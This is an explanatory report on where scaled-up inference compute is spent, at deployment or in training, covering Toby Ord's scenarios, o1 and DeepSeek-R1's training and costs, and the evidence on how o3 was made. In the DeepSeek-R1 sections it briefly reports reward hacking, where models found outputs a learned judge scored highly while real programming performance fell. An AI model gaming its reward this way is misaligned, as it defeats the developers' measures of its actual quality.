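# Where scaled-up inference compute is spent: at deployment or inside training

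## What is the difference between spending inference compute at deployment and spending it in training?

Inference means running a trained AI model to get output. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what output it gives for an input. Both take computing power, or "compute", and for years developers of large language models improved their systems mainly by using more of it for training. Since late 2024 they have also improved results by using more for inference, letting a model generate far more text per problem. Developers can do this at deployment, when a customer sends a request, or internally as part of training, to produce the attempts and data from which the next model learns. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in 2025 that the consequences for AI policy depend on which of these uses dominates.

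### What a model does when it runs

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 runs. The model's weights don't change during this process, so what it works out in one answer doesn't improve its answers to later customers unless someone saves the text and trains on it.

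Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. Trillions of such predictions yield a "base model". Post-training is everything the developer then does to the base model. It includes teaching the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, as well as reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Despite their names, both stages are part of training, as Ord pointed out in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The developer then deploys the finished model, giving customers access through a chat window or a programming interface.

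### Ways to spend more inference on one problem

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before answering. In the same interview, Ord compared pre-training to an employee's schooling and inference to the time the employee gets for the job. A report that had to be written in 10 minutes can now take 100 or 1,000, with time for a second draft. By Ord's account, though, a chain ten times as long becomes incoherent unless the developer uses a lot of reinforcement learning to keep it on track. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) plotted the benchmark scores of released models against the tokens they had used, and found that extra tokens raised scores less and less until scores stopped rising. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens at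 which scores stopped rising grew over time.

Developers can also sample many answers to the same question and submit the most common one, which is called majority voting. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so 64 runs give 64 different chains of thought and, often, several different answers. Voting works when the wrong answers vary. If a model gets a problem right only 30% of the time, the correct answer will still nearly always win a vote of 64, as long as no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time. But if one wrong answer turns up in 40% of the samples, adding more votes makes it more likely to win. Voting also needs answers that software can match with each other, such as numbers, so it is of little use for essays.

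If a verifier (a program, model or person that can tell whether an answer is right) is available, only one attempt needs to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 5% and k = 64, that is about 96%, whereas a vote among the same attempts could easily pick a wrong answer. The real figure is lower because attempts aren't independent, since a model that misreads a problem once tends to misread it again. If the verifier can also judge unfinished work, software can run a search that drops poor attempts early and extends promising ones.

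All of this takes extra compute. Sixty-four attempts take 64 times as much as one, and a chain of thought ten times as long takes at least ten times as much.

### Why the question came up in 2025

In November 2024, several news organisations reported within about a week of each other that bigger pre-training runs were improving models less than AI companies had hoped. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati (2024), in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, reported for The Information that OpenAI was developing new techniques to make up for the slowdown. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3, and it wasn't consistently better at programming. A Bloomberg story republished by NDTV said that a coming version of Google's Gemini had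 fallen short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better on evaluations than its predecessor, but by less than expected given its size and cost.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations*). Hu and Tong described inference as the way researchers hoped to get around the problem. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1, gave an extreme example from poker, where 20 seconds of thinking per hand had helped a program as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer.

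This evidence is weaker than the number of stories suggests. Most of it comes from unnamed people, and the stories may share sources. Sutskever had by then left OpenAI to found a competitor with its own alternative to scaling up pre-training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast released that week that he would bet on the continuation of the scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, though he wasn't certain. Ord conceded to 80,000 Hours that the slowdown is "somewhat disputed", but OpenAI's own conduct persuaded him. The company put about ten times GPT-4's compute into the model that became GPT-4.5, launched it quietly, and soon afterwards announced plans to retire it.

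The gains from scaling could also disappoint even if the scaling laws hold. Ord estimates that each halving of the remaining error takes about a million times as much compute, so a tenfold increase would remove little of it. The most common explanation for the disappointing gains is a shortage of good human-written text. Inference compute could help with this, because a model that runs for longer can produce better text to train on.

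### Ord's two scenarios

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord started from the Reuters story and asked two questions. The first is whether pre-training has stopped growing or only slowed. The second, which he considers more important, is whether the extra inference compute will "primarily be spent during deployment (like in o1 and R1)" or inside a larger and more complex post-training process. (o1 and R1 are reasoning models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, respectively.) On the use of inference compute in training, he pointed to suggestions that OpenAI had trained its o3 model on many runs of o1.

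In the deployment scenario, pre-trained models improve slowly or not at all, and new abilities come from running them for longer. Models still need some reinforcement learning to make use of a long chain of thought, but Ord assumes that this one-off training takes little compute compared with answering requests. In the training scenario, the developer uses heavy inference to get better output than the model would otherwise give, then trains on that output. The output might be high-quality synthetic text for pre-training the next base model. The process might also repeat, with each new model learning to produce directly what its predecessor could produce only with a lot of extra inference, and then getting extra inference of its own.

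In October 2025, Ord revised the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. The question hardly changed, but the report adds definitions that the February paper lacked. Scaling inference at deployment means using more compute to serve a request. Scaling inference during training means using more inference to complete some task better and then training models on the resulting data. Ord also added the example of xAI's Grok 4, whose training reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

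Many of Ord's conclusions became milder between February and October. Ord first wrote that rapid scaling at deployment would "derail" regulation based on training-compute thresholds, and later that it would "potentially undermine" it. Ord also changed the level at which pre-trained systems stop improving in the scenario, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the plateau is best read as an assumption of the scenario.

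Ord doesn't expect either scenario in its pure form. In both versions of the text, he treats inference "only" during training as a device for seeing its implications clearly, and adds that developers will realistically scale inference both in training and at deployment. The distinction therefore depends on where inference is "primarily" scaled, a word Ord mostly applies to where the growth in compute goes. Several of his conclusions depend instead on where the new abilities come from. These can differ, because a company could use most of its compute to answer customers while owing most of its progress to what it did in training.

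### Counting the compute

Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. N is the number of parameters (weights) that a model uses for each token. These are called active parameters, and they can be fewer than the model's total because many recent models send each token through only part of their weights. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the models in Ruiloba Portilla's data, has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, because each active weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, with 2N to run the model forwards and roughly 4N to work backwards through it and compute how each weight should change. Both figures are standard rules of thumb.

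Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a model has N = 10^11 active parameters and writes answers of 10,000 tokens, including chain of thought. Its developer runs reinforcement learning on 100,000 problems, going through the set 100 times with 64 attempts at each problem per pass. Training then generates 640 million attempts, or "rollouts", totaling 6.4×10^12 tokens.

| Activity | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
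|---|---|---|---|
| One customer answer | 10^4 | 2×10^11 | 2×10^15 |
| A billion customer answers | 10^13 | 2×10^11 | 2×10^24 |
| RL run: generating the attempts | 6.4×10^12 | 2×10^11 | about 1.3×10^24 |
| RL run: learning from them | 6.4×10^12 | 6×10^11 | about 3.8×10^24 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, discusses a figure of about 3×10^24 FLOP for training DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1. The billion answers and the RL run therefore each take compute of the same order as the whole training of a strong model from the end of 2024.

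Generating attempts during RL training is the same operation as answering customers. It uses the same weights and takes the same 2N FLOPs per token, but the 640 million answers in the RL run are used for training. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, has the model generate several attempts at each question, which is why SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, describes reinforcement learning as inference-heavy.

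Inference compute spent at deployment produces an answer for a customer, while inference compute spent in training improves the model. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at one geometry problem. At deployment, software might choose an answer by vote, return it to the customer and discard the other attempts. In training, a verifier grades each attempt and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the successful approaches more likely, and nobody needs to read the answers. If the compute is spent at deployment, the next customer with a geometry problem pays for 64 new attempts. If it is spent in training, that customer gets a model that is somewhat better at geometry on its first attempt, and the developer's bill for the reinforcement learning run is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion.

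Ord estimates a model's lifetime compute as C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of pre-training tokens, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens per answer. He omits the coefficients for simplicity. Including them gives 6ND + C_post-training + 2dNI, which triples the number of answers at which deployment compute matches pre-training compute. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord assumes N = 10^12, D = 10^13 and I = 10^3, which puts that point at 10^10 answers without the coefficients and 3×10^10 with them. The formula can't be used to work out how a developer divides its inference between deployment and training, because C_post-training combines the inference done during training with the compute used to learn from it.

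The rules of thumb are also rough. The 2N figure ignores the compute needed to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so it understates the compute used by very long chains of thought. The 6N figure applies only to tokens the developer trains on, so a developer who discards uninformative attempts will use less compute. FLOP are also a poor guide to financial cost, because chips that generate text one token at a time are partly idle. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that developers get 15–35% of their chips' peak speed in pre-training and only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of those ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs about twice as much as a FLOP of pre-training.

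### Internal use

Ord contrasts "external deployment" with a training programme inside the laboratory, but some inference belongs to neither. A developer can use a finished model internally to write code, do research or test a system before release, without training anything on the output. This internal use leaves the model's weights unchanged, as deployment does. Like training, it is hidden from outsiders and may speed up work on the next model, though through the engineers who use the results.

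Ord told 80,000 Hours that unequal access worried him most where a company, or its country's government, might put a million times the usual inference compute into its own important work. Such use would add little to total compute. In the example above, one problem with a million times the normal budget uses 2×10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what the billion customer answers took. A small share of the total is therefore weak evidence that internal use matters little.

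Inference compute used at deployment can also become part of training later. If a laboratory saves its coding agents' transcripts and trains on the successful ones months later, the compute that produced those transcripts then counts as inference during training. The same applies to customers' conversations if the company's terms allow it to train on them. An outside observer who could measure every token a company generated would therefore still need to know what the company did with the text. Total spending on research and development compute doesn't reveal the split either. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a minority of that spending, but the rest could have gone to experiments, abandoned training runs or internal use.

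## What did o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show?

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, becoming the first large developer to release a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and published its method. Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI went through o3 to GPT-6 Astra, which it began rolling out in September 2026, and DeepSeek is now on its V4 models. But o1 and R1 are still relevant here because Ord uses both as examples of inference spent at deployment, and R1 is documented well enough to check whether that is right.

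### OpenAI's two charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), opened with two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad in which each answer is a single number. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in the left plot and with the compute used per answer in the right plot. Accuracy in both is "pass@1", the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no absolute units.

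A logarithmic axis makes progress look as if it takes less compute than it does. Equal distances along the axis stand for equal multiples of compute, so a straight rising line means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. If one step along the axis is a tenfold increase, three steps take 1,000 times the compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about OpenAI's plots, where the compute required grows exponentially even though the plots look at first glance like healthy progress.

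OpenAI also gave scores for particular ways of using more compute at deployment. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote of 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples and picked the best. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved about 9% with one sample and 13% with a vote of 64. Voting used 64 times the compute and raised o1's score by nine points, but it raised the score of GPT-4o, which lacked the same training, by only about four. An early version of o1, o1-preview, reached 57% with a vote of 64, well below the later o1's 74% with one sample. OpenAI didn't explain how the training of the two versions differed, but whatever it changed improved the score more than 64 times the inference compute did.

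Voting added almost nothing outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the score on the biology questions dropped slightly. A good verifier helped much more. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where programs are checked against the judges' tests. With a strategy for choosing 50 submissions per problem from many candidates, it scored 213 points, about the median for human contestants. Fifty submissions picked at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

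OpenAI uses "train-time compute" to mean reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the left axis probably leaves out pre-training. If it included pre-training, the left-hand points would have to be versions of o1 with pre-training largely unfinished, which makes little sense. But the two axes can't be compared directly. As a commenter on the forum post *o1 a technical primer* pointed out, a company can survive spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but it can't spend that on each answer. The charts therefore don't show whether another million dollars would have helped more in training or at deployment.

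OpenAI also did not say how it varied the compute per answer. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter article on o1's successor, argues that these models are single language models trained with reinforcement learning, with no separate search procedure, and that many of OpenAI's plots are misleading about how the extra inference compute is used. In the left chart, if the more heavily trained versions also wrote longer answers, part of the gain that appears to come from training came from using more compute at deployment. OpenAI published nothing to settle whether they did, but DeepSeek's model did write longer answers as its training progressed.

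### Reinforcement learning with nothing else

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, and the product model, R1. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement on the training.

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. It suspected that human examples would limit the model, partly because people tend to leave checking and backtracking out of their written solutions. Instead, it used a short template to prompt its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to reason first and then answer, and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic.

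Simple rules set the reward. For mathematics, software compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to attempts that put their reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because software couldn't easily check them. It also decided against using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in large-scale reinforcement learning tend to find poor outputs that such a judge scores highly, known as reward hacking. This later happened with a reward model for helpfulness, when the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

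Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so 512 rollouts. Over 10,400 steps that makes about 5.3 million.

### How GRPO turns attempts into learning

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

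where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (The format reward drops out if all 16 attempts earned it, because it raises the mean by the same amount.) Training then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a much stronger effect than a common one. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing, although the developer has paid for the inference all the same.

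The full objective, which training tries to maximise, adds two brakes:

J = average over i of [ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) ] − β·D_KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model assigns to attempt i, divided by the probability the model assigned when it generated the attempt. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a successful attempt more than 1 + ε times as probable brings no further benefit. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which allows an elevenfold increase. A lower value would have cut off learning on many tokens, and a higher one risked instability. The last term, D_KL, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave it a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the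 whole run.

An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network of about the same size as the model to predict how well an attempt will turn out. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that this works badly for long chains of thought because the model may later revise or contradict its early steps, which makes the outcome hard to predict from a partial attempt. GRPO replaces the second network with the group's average. In effect, it runs the model more often instead of training a predictor.

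### Longer answers and higher scores

R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt at the start of training and 77.9% at the end. A majority vote raised the final score to 86.7%. The two 2024 exams have only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The gain over training is far too large to be noise, but the gap between R1-Zero's majority vote and o1's 83% is a single problem.

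The answers grew steadily longer during training, though DeepSeek did not reward length. Long attempts were more often correct, so training made them more common. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and surged after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped.

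The finished R1 writes more reasoning for harder problems. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the same problems with 711 tokens each. Sixteen votes from GPT-4o took more tokens in total than one answer from R1 but, according to Guo and colleagues, improved GPT-4o's score only minimally. R1 wasn't trained from GPT-4o, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, but it fits with what OpenAI found when it gave GPT-4o 64 votes.

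R1-Zero's rise would be less impressive if the model had seen the exam problems before, or if its base model had already picked up long reasoning from o1-style text on the web. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions from its training data, but it concedes that this doesn't catch paraphrases. On the 2025 exam, which didn't exist when DeepSeek trained the model, R1 solved 75%, against 80% for o1. DeepSeek also admits that the web pages it used for pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test the second possibility, it ran the same kind of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before o1 existed. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This gain is much smaller than R1-Zero's, but o1's text can't explain it. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in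 Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes a researcher who considers the evidence "now fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can give very high performance.

The base model still has to be good enough. In early trials with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME: as the answers grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves. The gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters and up. (The Qwen model, which did improve at 7 billion, was one specialised in mathematics.)

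### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages to fix these problems. In AlpacaEval 2.0, shown in the last column, another language model judges responses to open-ended requests.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024, one attempt | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
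|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of cleaned-up solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

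R1-Zero wrote the solutions used to train Dev1. DeepSeek had it attempt each of several thousand problems many times and kept the attempts that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3 (the ordinary chat model built on the same base) then rewrote them in a more natural style, and people checked the results. Because the dataset was small, Dev1 scored almost 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, but the next round of reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss.

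For Dev3, DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem from the model produced by that round and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 samples on other subjects such as writing and translation, many of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training. Both times it fine-tuned, it started again from the base model. R1 was therefore trained on text that R1-Zero and Dev2 wrote, but it doesn't contain the weights that reinforcement learning produced in those models. Training on that text was enough to bring the base model to 78.1%.

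The final stage took 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. Mathematics scores barely moved, and most of the improvement was in how well the model followed instructions and how judges rated its answers. At inference, a vote among 64 attempts raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, the same as R1-Zero's score with voting. At least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems, which is the highest score a perfect verifier could have reached by choosing among them.

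### What it cost

Guo and colleagues put the whole process at 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero cost $202,000, the fine-tuning data $10,000 and the training of R1 itself $82,000. These figures cover the final runs and leave out earlier experiments on smaller models, failed approaches and staff.

The base model cost far more to train. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. An H800 can do at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At the 15–35% of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training, the run would take 2.6–6.1 million GPU-hours and cost $5–12 million at the same rental price. The later stages therefore added between 2% and 6% to the cost.

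Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil's earlier estimate that R1's training took about 6×10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of the compute for the base model. This looks too high, because DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours would yield only 5.3×10^23 FLOP even at the chips' peak speed. At the 5–20% of peak that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, they would yield between 3×10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, or 1–3% of pre-training compute.

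### Teaching smaller models

DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 samples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The small models learned to imitate the text, a method called distillation, and did no reinforcement learning of their own. The smallest solved 28.9% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt, three times as many as GPT-4o.

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do as well through reinforcement learning as through distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step as for R1-Zero, and compared the result with a distilled model of the same size.

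| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distilled from the larger model | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test, and its single attempts beat the directly trained model's majority vote over 64 attempts. The directly trained model generated more than five million attempts during training, while the distilled one was trained on fewer than a million samples, most of them correct solutions from a much stronger teacher model. This is only one comparison with one recipe, and DeepSeek expects that adding reinforcement learning after distillation would do better than either method alone. The compute for distillation also excludes what was needed to train the teacher. But once the teacher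 exists, its inference can produce training data for any number of other models with little additional compute. DeepSeek spent only 5,000 GPU-hours creating the fine-tuning data.

### Do they belong under deployment?

Ord understandably places o1 and R1 under deployment. Both generate thousands of reasoning tokens for each request, and whoever runs them pays for those tokens.

R1 supports his claim about the amount of compute. By the 2N and 6N rules, generating R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts and learning from them took as much compute as about 21 million user answers of the same length. A million people asking one question a day would use that much in three weeks. Since DeepSeek released R1's weights for anyone to download, many of those answers also run on other companies' chips. The reinforcement learning took little compute compared with pre-training.

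Ord is less convincing on where the ability came from. In his October report, he assumes that the gains from reinforcement learning stay small compared with those from scaling up inference at deployment. But R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, whereas voting on the finished model's answers added less than nine points. Training also made the answers much longer, so some of the 62-point gain came from using more compute at deployment, and how much is disputed. Still, running the base model for longer could not have produced this result on its own, because long chains of thought became useful only through training on 5.3 million rollouts.

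R1 also fits Ord's own description of inference during training. DeepSeek used extra inference to sample several responses and keep the correct ones, which gave better output than a single attempt would, and then trained on them. It did this for Dev1, Dev3 and the six small models. DeepSeek also tried a more ambitious version, without success, using Monte Carlo tree search. In this method, which was behind the Go program AlphaGo, software explores many possible continuations and a second network scores how promising they are. DeepSeek planned to train on the solutions found this way and repeat the process. But text offers vastly more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough scoring network, so the improvement didn't build up from round to round.

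The same test can't be run on o1, because OpenAI never published the number of rollouts used in training or the compute used to learn from them. *OpenAI o1 results*, a write-up by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC reasoning benchmark, describes o1 as applying chain of thought "at both training time and test time". OpenAI's account of large-scale reinforcement learning also implies a great many rollouts. If the reports that o1 generated training data for o3 are right, some of o1's inference compute was also spent on training its successor.

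## How was o3 produced, and how good is the evidence?

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1, and released a model of that name on 16 April 2025. OpenAI has said that o3 took about ten times as much training compute as o1. o3 was Ord's first example of a laboratory putting inference compute into training, but the example relies on o1 having written some of o3's training data, which is much less certain.

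### Where the claim comes from

Ord cited no source for the "suggestions" about o3 that he mentioned in February 2025, and nothing in the paper's reference list deals with o3's training. The only news story on the list, by Hu and Tong for Reuters, appeared a month before OpenAI announced o3.

By October, Ord had made the claim more firmly, writing that "reports suggest" OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. This version has no footnote either. The nearest footnote is for the next sentence, which is about xAI's Grok 4, and it cites an Interconnects article on that model.

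Ord used the word "may" both times. Later in the October report, he says that nobody has yet seen a laboratory succeed at repeating this process, with each language model learning from its predecessor's amplified output. He could have named o3 there as a first step if he had regarded it as an established case.

### Branwen's argument

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made a fuller case in January 2025, a month before Ord's first paper. He argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next model, and that most discussions of o1 had missed this.

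o1 sometimes reaches a right answer only after a long chain of thought full of dead ends. If the developer knows the answer, software can pick out the attempts that reached it. The developer can then cut the dead ends and train a new model on what remains, so that it goes more directly to a solution o1 had stumbled on. Every problem that o1 solves thereby becomes an item of training data for o3.

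Branwen also gave a reason why a developer short of chips might prefer training to serving an expensive model. More inference raises a given model's score quickly, but the gains soon run out, and further progress then needs a better model to do the searching. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more compute per answer. He doubted that it brought in much training data, because OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' conversations unless they agree to it. If he is right, OpenAI has to generate most of the data itself, and outsiders see only the finished model, just as Go players saw little of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero while it trained by playing itself.

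Branwen presented all this as his own inference. He wrote that he was trying to figure out what OpenAI's staff were thinking, and his main clue was how optimistic they had become in public posts and some private communications. He didn't claim that anyone had told him how OpenAI trained o3. The staff's optimism is weak evidence about the method, because they would have been just as optimistic if ordinary reinforcement learning had kept working.

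One reader asked where the feedback would come from in subjects where, unlike in mathematics and programming, software usually can't tell whether an answer is right. The reader also pointed out that o1 had reached correct answers on the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, with wrong proofs on nearly every question, so OpenAI could hardly have trained it on formally checked proofs. Branwen replied that a developer who insisted on valid proofs would have almost no successes left to learn from, and should keep any transcript with the right answer. Either training on those transcripts or reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer would explain the wrong proofs, so they don't help distinguish the two methods.

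Other outsiders guessed differently. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning benchmark, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 relied on chains of thought that human experts had produced and labelled. He had early access to o3's results, but he too said he could only speculate about how the model worked.

### What journalists reported

Journalists reported that OpenAI was using o1 to make training data for a different model, Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5. In August 2024, before o1's release, The Information cited a person with knowledge of the situation who said that OpenAI was generating this data with a large version of "Strawberry", the codename for o1. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry AI is reportedly the secret sauce behind next-gen Orion* compared Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a Stanford method in which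 a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process. In the autumn of 2024, Entrepreneur repeated that OpenAI had been using o1 to train Orion.

These stories may be the "reports" Ord had in mind, though he doesn't say so. If the source was right, OpenAI was already using one model's reasoning to train another some months before it announced o3. That makes it more plausible that OpenAI trained o3 this way, but it isn't evidence that it did.

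o1's data could also have reached o3 indirectly, if OpenAI had built o3 on top of Orion. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an attempt by a forecasting group to reconstruct how OpenAI's models descend from one another, considers this possible but less likely. Its best guess is that OpenAI built the o3 of December 2024 on GPT-4o and the o3 of April 2025 on GPT-4.1, a newer and cheaper base model.

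The group used two kinds of clue, knowledge cutoff dates and prices. A reasoning model with a different cutoff date from a base model was probably built on a different base, and models with similar prices are probably similar in size. The post adds, as a rule of thumb, that OpenAI has probably been using its smartest models to produce training data for those still in post-training, which is close to what Branwen argued. But the post is explicitly guesswork, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who used to work at OpenAI, gave no input.

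### What OpenAI has said

When o3 was announced, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. A forum post titled *o3* quotes him as going on to say that "o3 is powered by further scaling up RL beyond o1". The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that McAleese contrasted this with the older practice of training chat models mainly on human feedback.

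OpenAI (2025) said in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, the announcement of the April release, that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. It also used reinforcement learning to train o3 to use tools, such as web search and a Python interpreter, and to judge when to use them. The announcement doesn't mention training data written by o1.

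The sentence about training compute appears in a passage on reinforcement learning, so it probably refers to that stage and excludes pre-training. A chart from the launch livestream, which places the final o3 at ten times o1's compute, supports this reading. The presenters didn't explain the compute axis, but Epoch AI, which uses the tenfold increase to forecast how far reasoning models can scale, thinks it most likely refers to reasoning training. Neither the chart nor the announcement gives an absolute number of FLOP, so the amount of compute could still be small after a tenfold increase.

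The two increases in OpenAI's sentence may also be largely the same one. If o3 wrote chains of thought ten times as long as o1's during reinforcement learning, the same number of attempts would have taken at least ten times the compute, so OpenAI could have reached the extra order of magnitude without making any more attempts. The announcement is also consistent with OpenAI making many more attempts of a similar length and letting the model write longer answers only after training.

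### Three ways to get from o1 to o3

OpenAI could simply have continued with reinforcement learning. If it started from o1's weights, o1 would have generated the first attempts, but the model would have changed slightly after one update. If it started again from a base model, o1 might have played no part.

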